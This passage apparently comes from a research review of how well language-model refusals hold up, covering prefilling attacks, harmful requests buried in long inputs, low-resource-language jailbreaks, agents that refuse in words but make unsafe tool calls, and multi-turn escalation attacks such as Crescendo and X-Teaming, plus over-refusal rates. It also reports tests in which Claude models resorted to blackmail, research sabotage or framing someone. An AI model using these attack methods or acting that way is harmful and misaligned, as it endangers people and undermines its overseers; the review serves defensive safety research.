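Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain shallow alignment differently in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that safety training does reach later positions, but the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, are weaker there, so learning stops before it is complete. To find where learning is incomplete, they look for tokens that the base model still prefers more strongly than the chat model does. They then train the chat model with a penalty on the 100 tokens for which this difference is largest in harmful contexts, and use a blend of the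 two models' outputs as a teacher to preserve its general abilities.

This method searches for cut-off positions where the model needs more training, rather than choosing them at random. On the Llama 2 chat model, it reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 23.0% to 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for recovery examples. Results on newer models were more mixed, with the success rate falling from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen 3 but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5.

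If weak gradients were the main obstacle, recovery examples should do poorly too, since they rely on the same kind of training. They did almost as well, which fits Qi and colleagues' simpler explanation that the data never showed a refusal in the middle of an answer. The diagnostic is also hard to interpret. Probabilities add up to one, so if the two models differ, some tokens must be more likely under the base model, and most of the ones that Bach and colleagues found were punctuation and formatting. Penalising these tokens clearly works, but it isn't clear that it works by completing unfinished safety training. Developers can use random depth to reach later positions, and a targeted search may also work.

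### Reading the model's own signal during the answer

It may be possible to get refusals at any point in an answer without retraining. The chat template places a short marker before each of the model's answers, and refusal training nearly always puts the refusal straight after this marker. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model switch to a refusal.

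They built two defences on this. In one, the system pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, inserts the marker in a copy of the answer and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those contain a refusal, the system stops the real answer and shows the refusal. In the other, a linear classifier reads the model's activations at the inserted marker and decides whether to stop the answer. They trained the classifier on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations and did not change the model's weights.

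To test depth, they fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens and used the beginnings as prefills. After a 500-token prefill, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four benchmarks, while a version trained on recovery examples refused between 47% and 61% of the time. The classifier stayed close to 100% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens on every open model they tested. Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as strongly aligned at depth, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill and more than 95% after 500 tokens with the marker inserted.

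Recovery training therefore still works somewhat beyond the lengths it was trained on, if the Gemma version followed Qi and colleagues' limit of 100 tokens, but it weakens with distance, much as a robot policy does when friction moves outside the range used in the simulator. The comparison with the classifier is slightly unfair to recovery training, because Zhang and colleagues credited the retrained model only if a stock refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, while the classifier only had to raise a flag.

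The result also suggests why shallow models fail. As answers grew longer, activations at the inserted marker separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly, while activations at the latest word of the answer separated them less clearly. So the model contains the information needed to refuse, but ordinary generation doesn't use it. On that view, random-depth training teaches the model to act on what it already represents, and a system that reads the signal directly can do without such training. As with other classifiers of this kind, though, such a system may have learned to detect alarming words instead of harm, since a long harmful answer contains many of them.

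Checking the signal works only where the developer controls generation. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave the check out, whereas recovery training stays in the weights until someone fine-tunes it away. The check can also let through whatever the model writes before the first pause.

### Harmful requests inside long inputs

Placing a harmful request next to a long document usually makes models less safe. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 harmful instructions with related documents averaging 5,424 words. Each model was given every instruction twice, once before the document and once after it, and passed on that instruction only if both answers were safe. These results were compared with results for the same instructions given alone.

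Requiring two safe answers lowers the score even if the document has no effect. The last column below shows what each model would score if its two answers were independent and each as likely to be safe as its answer to the bare instruction.

| Model | Instruction alone | With document, both placements safe | Expected from two independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 81% |
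| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55% |

Most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku could come from the scoring, but the drops for the two small open models are far too large to come mostly from the scoring. The combined score doesn't show which placement is worse.

Length is only part of the explanation. When Lu and colleagues varied the length of the document, the Llama models became steadily less safe as it grew, while GPT-4o became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. Documents on the same subject as the request reduced safety more than unrelated text or random words did. GPT-4o's problem therefore seems to be the presence of relevant material, which a developer would not train against by padding refusal examples with random text.

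These models date from 2024. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested newer ones as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5's stayed high throughout. More refusals didn't necessarily mean better judgement, because GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Moving the padding from before the task to after it made performance deteriorate faster, but they report that comparison only for task scores, not refusals.

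A harmful request may also be spread across many positions. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test of 15 frontier models in which fragments of a harmful aim are scattered through up to 64,000 tokens, followed by a neutral question that requires the model to combine them. The test scores any answer that does not achieve the harmful aim as safe, so a model that fails to connect the fragments gets the same credit as one that connects them and refuses.

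### What training on varied placement would need

The closest thing to a training set with varied placement is a dataset from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), also called *LongSafety*. Its 17,000 examples average about 41,000 tokens. In two of its eight tasks, the researchers insert harmful statements into documents at depths spaced 5% apart, from the beginning to the end.

Fine-tuning on the dataset raised safety scores in all six models tested, and the gains held for inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, although training inputs only went up to 32,000. On the test tasks that hide harmful material in part of a document, five models improved by 1.5 to 8 points and one got 9 points worse. The tests were multiple choice, so they measure whether a model can pick a safe answer from a list, which is easier than writing one.

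To see whether the long documents mattered, Huang and colleagues removed them and kept the same questions and answers, mixing in ordinary long-document tasks in both cases:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| Safety questions without documents | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Safety questions with documents | 54.5% | 63.7% |

They correctly conclude that short safety data can't replace long safety data, but the short data delivered well over half of the gain in both models.

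None of this isolates the effect of placement. The inserted texts were statements, not user requests, and there was no comparison with a model trained on the same material at a fixed depth. No study described here has trained a model on harmful requests at random positions in long inputs and measured what the randomness added.

To test the effect of request position, a developer could build two training sets from the same intents and documents, one with the request always at the end and one with the request at a random depth. Leaving a band of depths, say from 40% to 60%, out of the random-depth set and then testing there would show whether refusals generalize to depths not seen in training. Harmless requests would have to appear at the same depths as harmful ones, or the model could learn to refuse whenever a document contains an instruction.

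Labelling would be the hard part, because moving a sentence can change who is asking. A sentence that is the user's own request at the end of their message may just be dialogue in the middle of a pasted crime novel, and a user who wants a summary of the chapter should get one. Each training example would therefore need to show that the user wants the buried request answered, such as with an opening line asking the model to answer every question in the document.

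## Varying language

Language is relatively safe to randomize, but most safety datasets don't vary it. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a review of 144 safety datasets, 113 of which were only in English. Many models refuse less reliably in low-resource languages (those with little digital text to learn from). The gap varies a lot between models, though, and some now fail most often in English.

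### From GPT-4 to current models

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 315 harmful prompts that translators had put into nine languages. Harmful answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Javanese, as in high-resource ones, such as Chinese and Italian. Yong, Menghini and Bach's *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) and Shen and colleagues' *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported a similar weakness.

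Some models still refuse harmful prompts much less often in low-resource languages than in English. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of harmful prompts in English and 1% in Yoruba. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. *LSR* used only 14 prompts per language, so a single response changes a refusal rate by about seven percentage points.

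*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 harmful requests in English and on versions of them in 59 other languages. The last column gives refusals of matched harmless prompts.

| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, other languages | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
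| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

A developer who tested Olmo only in English would have found no failures. However, the translated prompts also name different harmful things from the originals, which could explain part of Llama's better score outside English.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 18.1% of the time in US English and 11.2% in Mexican Spanish, while attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 11% of the time in both. In Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to between 97.5% and 98.1% of harmful requests in each of seven languages. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better in Hindi (99.6%) than in English (98.4%), but it also refused more harmless requests in Hindi (1.1%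 against 0.4%), so it may simply be more cautious in that language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, pools its results across the same seven languages, none of which is low-resource.

### Training in one language and testing in another

To test how far refusals generalize, Krasnodębska and colleagues took two Llama 3.1 models whose refusal direction other developers had removed and trained them with preference optimization on pairs of refusals and harmful answers. The table gives attack success averaged over Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which they class as low-resource.

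| Training languages | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Eleven languages, without English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

English examples alone restored most refusals. In the larger model, adding more languages helped further, and attack success in Slovenian fell from 19.8% with English only to 1.5% with all twelve languages. But the full set had twelve times as many examples, so the gain may come partly from quantity. In the smaller model, the full set did worst. After English-only training, that model often replied in English to prompts in Czech, Slovak or Slovenian, which may have made refusing easier.

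They also trained the 8B model on each language separately, with the same number of examples each time. In seven of the eleven other languages, attacks succeeded less often after training in English than after training in the language being tested. After training in Latvian, the model still answered 35% of harmful requests in English. If training uses only one language, the best choice therefore seems to be the one the model knows best.

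Krasnodębska and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that refusals transfer better between related languages. Refusals transferred well between Spanish and Portuguese, with attack success of about 2% in both directions. But the model trained in Polish did slightly better in Spanish (4.7%) than in Czech (5.6%), and refusals transferred poorly between Lithuanian and Latvian (14% and 18%).

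### How many languages are enough?

Neuwinger and colleagues trained on 44 languages, including English, and tested on 16 others as well. The harmful requests in the test came from a different benchmark, so they were new too.

| Model | Trained languages, before and after | Other languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
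| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Safety improved almost as much in languages absent from training as in the others. Some of the absent languages had close relatives in the training set, but neither a relative nor a familiar script was necessary. Basque has no known living relatives, and Georgian has its own script, yet attack success on the Llama model fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian. Zulu improved much less, even though the training set included Swahili, a related language in the same script. The Apertus model's attack success rate in Zulu fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. A model's existing proficiency in a language may matter more than which languages are in the safety data.

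The same model translated the training and test prompts, so these results show transfer to new languages but not to variants built in a new way. They also compare each model with itself before training, so they don't show how many of the 44 languages were needed.

There is little evidence on how many training languages are needed. *CultureGuard* (2025) trained on 2 to 12 languages and tested on 20. Performance rose considerably between two and four languages, with diminishing returns after that. However, the study trained a classifier to detect unsafe content, which is easier than teaching a chat model when to refuse. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training Gemma 2 9B on high-resource languages alone reduced attack success to 1.16% on a multilingual benchmark. Training on a few well-chosen languages may therefore provide much of the benefit in a model that already understands the others.

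### One refusal signal, triggered unevenly

Such transfer makes sense if a model uses the same internal signal to refuse in every language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested this by computing the refusal direction from prompts in one language and removing it while the model answered harmful prompts in another. According to Ivanova's summary in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), removing the English direction nearly always made models comply in the other languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well.

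Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the original 14, so Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B. The last column below is a silhouette score, which measures how well the model's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts. It is near 1 when the two kinds of prompt form distinct clusters and near 0 when the clusters overlap.

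| Language | Compliance with harmful prompts | After adding the English refusal direction | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

Adding the English direction roughly halved compliance in Tajik and Bashkir, so the model can refuse in those languages. Harmful prompts in them don't trigger refusal reliably, probably because the model hardly distinguishes them from harmless ones.

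Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts did little in any language. To show this, Ivanova had to allow for compliance that was already high, and measured the share of the remaining room that an intervention used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

After she removed the Bashkir direction, the model's compliance with Bashkir prompts fell from 88% to about 72%, which gives $\Delta = (0.72 - 0.88)/0.12 \approx -1.3$. Removing a genuine refusal direction should raise compliance, so the 72% doesn't show a successful attack. When the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap, as they do in Bashkir, the difference between their averages is mostly noise.

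*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests that the failure comes later in the process, with models encoding the concepts in harmful prompts but not connecting them to refusal. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal in most of the combinations of language and model tested. Literal translations and culturally adapted versions had very similar activations. This similarity doesn't establish that models recognize the harm, because a model could represent both versions alike without representing either as harmful.

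According to *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), refusal is largely independent of language in some architectures and tied to it in others. Where languages share a refusal signal, developers can exploit it. *One Anchor for All* (2026) describes using English safety data to update only the neurons involved in safety across several languages, which made models that process images and text safer in languages absent from training. Where a model barely recognises harm in a language, English examples help less, and the model probably needs more ordinary text in that language as well as more refusals.

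### Building multilingual safety data

Chat models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, which makes the obvious method awkward. Neuwinger and colleagues get around this by translating the prompt without its harmful part. For the stop-sign question, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Replace the words that make the request harmful with a labelled blank: "What tools do I need to cut down [object]?"
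2. Translate the sentence around the blank and have a second model check the result.
3. Fill the blank in the new language with harmful choices, such as a stop sign or a level-crossing barrier.
4. Fill it again with harmless choices, such as a dead apple tree, to get matching prompts that the model should answer.
5. Where something local fits, make a further version with it.

Safety experts fluent in 11 languages rated samples of the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some refusals counted as over-refusals may be correct. Human checking can be more thorough for smaller sets. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in ten languages for which professionals proofread the machine translations twice. Krasnodębska and colleagues had a model write the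 requests directly in each language instead of translating them.

Translated requests mostly cover harms that English speakers thought of, and leave out local extremist groups or slurs. Neuwinger and colleagues found that adding local references made attacks less successful on most of the leading models they tested. When they held the wording fixed, local and generic versions succeeded about equally often, but the requests on which they succeeded overlapped by only 40% to 45%. Local harms therefore add coverage even though they don't make attacks stronger.

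The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends testing language and culture both separately and together. It also lists mixed-language prompts and prompts in an unusual script as distinct weaknesses. Training on each language separately may not cover these weaknesses. The training data also needs plenty of harmless mixed-language prompts, because many bilingual people routinely write that way, including speakers of Kazakh and Russian in Kazakhstan.

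A refusal should normally be in the user's language. GPT-OSS 20B had an attack success rate of at most 2% on Krasnodębska and colleagues' test, but it almost always refused with the same English sentence, which someone who reads only Latvian couldn't understand. Attack success rates don't reveal this problem, so developers also need to check the language of the answers.

Giving each language equal numbers of examples is a reasonable start, but it doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. Neuwinger and colleagues included harmless prompts in every training language, yet after supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 7B's over-refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 28.4% outside English while staying at 10.3% in English. Preference optimization lowered the non-English rate only to 19.8%. A milder version of the same problem can appear in ordinary use. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused no medical questions in English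 but 2% in Zulu, although GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% across nine languages.

Later training can also undo the balance. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after one pass of harmless fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts. A developer who adapts a model to a new market should therefore include refusals in that language in the training data.

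### Do failures matter if the answers are poor?

A common objection is that a model that can barely write Yoruba can't give a Yoruba speaker much dangerous help. Some attack success rates do fall sharply under a stricter judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored 150 answers to requests in low-resource languages. Of these, 96% counted as successful attacks under a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% under a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% under the strictest judge. In 31 of 50 answers, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English.

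Ivanova's compliance figures have a similar weakness, since they count every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance. GPT-4o Mini refused only 1% of the prompts in Yoruba, but when people scored its answers, they judged 41% to be successful attacks. Poor answers can account for the rest, though 41% is still a serious failure rate.

Failures are also less common in a model's weakest languages than in some it handles better. Before Neuwinger and colleagues trained it, Olmo 3 7B failed most often in Korean, Thai and Slovak (35% to 39%) and much less often in Welsh, Armenian and Amharic (4% to 6%). The most likely explanation is that it was good enough at Korean to help with harmful requests but had been trained on few Korean refusals, and that it could hardly write Welsh or Amharic.

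A language can move from the harmless group to the dangerous one as a model improves. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), 87% of Qwen3 8B's answers in Swahili were invalid before it was fine-tuned on other languages. Afterwards, invalid answers fell by about 10% and unsafe ones rose correspondingly. This doesn't always happen, since Llama 3 8B became slightly safer. Olmo may have changed in Amharic as Qwen did in Swahili, because attack success rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after safety training that included Amharic.

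So the objection holds only while a model's answers in a language are poor, and developers can't assume they will still be poor in the next release. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) used automatic language identification to confirm support for 134 languages in GPT-5.4 and 140 in Claude Opus 4.6, but did not measure the quality of the answers. Anthropic's refusal figures for Opus 4.6 cover seven languages.

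## Varying conversation structure: system prompts, tools and several turns

Most refusal examples, in any language, have one user message, little or no system prompt and no tools. Deployed models often work under other conditions. A company's system prompt may run to several pages, an agent may be able to send emails or move money, and a user's harmful aim may become clear only in the sixth message. Refusals learned from single messages only partly carry over to these settings.

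### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put 384 harmful requests to five open models, first in plain chat and then with tools for finance, healthcare, education or law. The tools could start a wire transfer, for example, or change a student's grade. Fixed rules checked every call for forbidden actions, such as leaving out a required authorization. Their main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

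$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

The last three columns of the table break $\Delta$ down by system prompt.

| Model | Refused in chat | $\Delta$ overall | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety reminders | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
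| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety reminders narrowed the gap in every model without closing it. Command R's figure is low because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, not because it showed good judgement. Every one of those calls was unsafe. The presence of tools may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts with tools were also worded differently, naming the tool to use.

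Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these influences in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* by keeping each request fixed and changing only the instructions and tools around it. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The table gives refusal rates for five of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent-style system prompt | Tools shown, but told to answer in words | Told to use the tool |
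|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

The agent-style system prompt had no consistent effect. Showing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, and telling the models to act lowered them further. A judge model scored the answers in the first two conditions, while software checked for the relevant tool calls in the others, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

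The format of the tool descriptions may be responsible for much of this. Developers usually describe tools in a structured computer format called a schema. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of a set of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. They then measured how well the refusal direction from ordinary chat separated harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

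| Input to Llama 3.1 8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent input | 0.916 |
| Agent, with tool schemas | 0.740 |
| Agent, with schemas whose words are replaced by nonsense | 0.776 |
| Agent, with the same tools described in plain text | 0.885 |

Neither length nor the meaning of the tool descriptions made much difference. Pan and colleagues suggest that training for tool use repeatedly pairs schemas with action, so a schema becomes a cue to act, much as list formats can. To counter this, they have the model judge each request with the tools described in plain text, and supply the schemas only if it judges the request safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate from 23.8% to 70.6% without any training. It remains an open question whether training on refusal examples that contain schemas would work as well.

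Rodríguez and colleagues also found that when tools were present, the models' activations still clearly distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the models needed a stronger harmfulness signal before they refused. As with role-play, the weak point seems to be the link between recognising harm and refusing.

An evaluator who reads only a model's text can miss that it also called a tool to act on a harmful request. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), seven open models could fetch a web page relevant to a harmful request, and 33.6% of their calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. Fetching a page does little harm by itself, but an agent that sent a payment while refusing in writing would already have caused harm. Counting only calls can also mislead, since Mistral 7B rarely fetched the page but 64.5% of its responses without a call were harmful.

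Fewer refusals don't always mean more harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared GPT-6-Luna with DrugAgent, an agent built on it. The agent explicitly refused 8.7% of harmful requests, against 46.0% for the model alone, but attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against the agent and 2.7% against the model. With another agent, CACTUS, the success rate of automated rewording attacks on GPT-5.2 fell from 56% to 36%.

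The wording of the system prompt can matter as much as the tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that changing the wording shifted the safety of tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points in six frontier models. There is less evidence about the prompt's length. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B refused 18% of off-topic requests with a one-paragraph system prompt, 75% with six paragraphs and 71% with eight. These requests were not harmful, and each added paragraph brought new instructions, so the result doesn't show how length alone affects safety refusals.

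### Adding tools and system prompts to chat training

When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models in 2025, nearly all of its reinforcement learning environments for harmlessness were chats without tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this gap is largely why those models sometimes misbehaved as agents. Their three tests place a model in a fictional company where it can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so an average of 22% of the time across the tests. Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether other parts of training had encouraged the behavior, but it became less common during reinforcement learning, which counts against that explanation.

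To test whether more varied environments would help, they started from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 and trained it on several mixtures. The original environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak attempt with a short system prompt or none. For the augmented versions, they left the user's message unchanged and made two additions:

- definitions of tools, which were never necessary or useful for the request;
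- longer and more varied system prompts, some describing a situation in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable.

Mixing these environments with the original ones made performance on the misbehavior tests improve faster during training. The post's introduction says the change "substantially reduced" misbehavior, but its results section calls the improvement "small but significant".

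This is close to a direct test of context randomization, since the requests stayed the same while their surroundings changed. But the evaluations measured whether a model did something harmful on its own initiative, not whether it refused a user's harmful request. Kutasov and colleagues also made both additions together, so either one could account for the gain. Some of the new system prompts made the right decision harder, and harder examples might have helped even without more variety. A small set of ordinary chats giving ethical advice also reduced the same misbehavior, so structural variety isn't the only thing that works.

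Training on scenarios resembling the tests gave narrower protection. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with broader methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence for broader training.

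### Teaching agents to refuse

Refusal training without tools sometimes reduces harmful tool calls too. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers. Tool calls on new harmful requests fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and all three still called the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests. In the other four models, the training also damaged ordinary tool use, and two of them stopped calling the tool for harmless requests altogether. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might turn out differently.

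In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on agent tasks. They began with 240 abstract chains of actions, such as searching the web, downloading a file and sending a message. A language model turned each chain into harmful and harmless requests, using different concrete tools for the same action. Another model tried to carry out the requests to identify any that lacked necessary details. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with complete sequences of tool calls. Because both kinds of request came from the same chains, a model could infer little from the list of available tools about whether to refuse.

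They tested the models on 176 harmful AgentHarm tasks and 176 harmless counterparts:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | With only a prompt telling it to refuse | Harmless tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0.6% | 0% → 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 44.3% | 0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 61.4% | 0.6% → 12.5% |

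The refusals carried over from training tasks written by a model to test tasks written by people. However, the tasks are openly harmful, so the results don't show how the models would handle tasks whose harm is disguised.

Later training methods had similar results on the same benchmark. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), training on agents' own failures raised refusal rates from 9–22% to 78–84% across five categories of harm. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B refused 87% of the harmful tasks when training included explicit safety checks, but 59% when training included only a general space for reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore matters, as well as whether the examples include tools.

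### Harmful aims that emerge over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, each message may look harmless on its own, and the model's earlier answers make the next step seem like a natural continuation. Single-turn safety training can do little to prevent such attacks. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes two small models that read images and text, each trained on a different single-turn safety dataset. Both scored about 73 out of 100 for safety on single-turn tests, but 27 and 24 on multi-turn tests. Training on multi-turn conversations improved safety on both kinds of test.

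Part of the apparent advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-turn attacks comes from making more attempts. *TRACE* (2026) cites earlier work in which trying variations of a single-turn attack recovered much of that advantage. A fair comparison should therefore give both kinds of attack the same number of attempts.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced XGuard-Train, a multi-turn training set of 30,000 conversations averaging about five turns, based on 10,000 harmful requests. One model wrote plans for reaching a harmful goal through conversation, each with its own persona and setting. A second model carried out each plan, adjusting its messages to the target model's answers, and a third scored those answers for harm. Where an attack succeeded, the researchers replaced the harmful answers with refusals.

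They compared a subset of 14,000 conversations with SafeMTData, an older, smaller set from the developers of an attack called ActorAttack. The table shows attack success rates against Qwen2.5 7B.

| Safety conversations added to general data | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 79.2% |
| SafeMTData | 8.8% | 77.4% |
| XGuard-Train | 18.2% | 40.9% |

Each dataset worked best against the attack associated with it and did little against the other. Transfer was better in some other cases. Training Llama 3.1 8B on XGuard-Train cut ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%. Training Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData cut the success rate of Crescendo, which escalates gradually, from 60% to 12%, but X-Teaming still succeeded 92% of the time.

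In *TRACE* (unrelated to the other paper of that name), Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) retested a model trained on XGuard-Train against seven attacks. They also trained their own version of Llama 3.1 8B on conversations from the first five attacks in the table, leaving out the last two.

| Attack | Original Llama 3.1 8B | XGuard-Train | Miah and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 58.3% | 20.8% |
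| Crescendo | 74.2% | 28.3% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 19.2% | 4.2% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 79.2% | 21.7% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 65.0% | 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door (unseen) | 80.8% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| AMA (unseen) | 48.3% | 23.3% | 19.2% |

Training on XGuard-Train reduced the success rate of every attack, but by very different amounts. X-Teaming, the attack that generated the dataset's conversations, still succeeded more than half the time, while Crescendo, which was not used in training, succeeded less than half as often as before. Whether training included an attack therefore doesn't fully predict how well the model resists it. Attacks like X-Teaming that adapt to the model's answers may stay effective because they can find conversations that the training set lacks.

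In Miah and colleagues' model, the average attack success rate fell from 79.0% to 12.5% for the five attacks used in training and from 64.6% to 19.6% for the two unseen ones. Most of the protection carried over to the unseen attacks, but the variety of attacks in training may not be the main reason, because the model also learned to write an assessment before every answer. In it, the model lists signs of manipulation and weighs a harmless reading of the conversation against a harmful one.

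Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied several training methods to the same conversations in *ShallowDefend*, which makes it easier to see what the data contributes. They randomly assigned each harmful request to one of five attack families and mixed the attacks with an equal number of harmless conversations of similar form and length. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers on three multi-turn benchmarks not used in training. The last column shows their own method, which uses reinforcement learning to make the model state a decision before it replies.

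| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with a stated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak | 40% | 13% | 3% |
| CoSafe | 15% | 12% | 2% |
| MHJ (written by people) | 62% | 45% | 42% |

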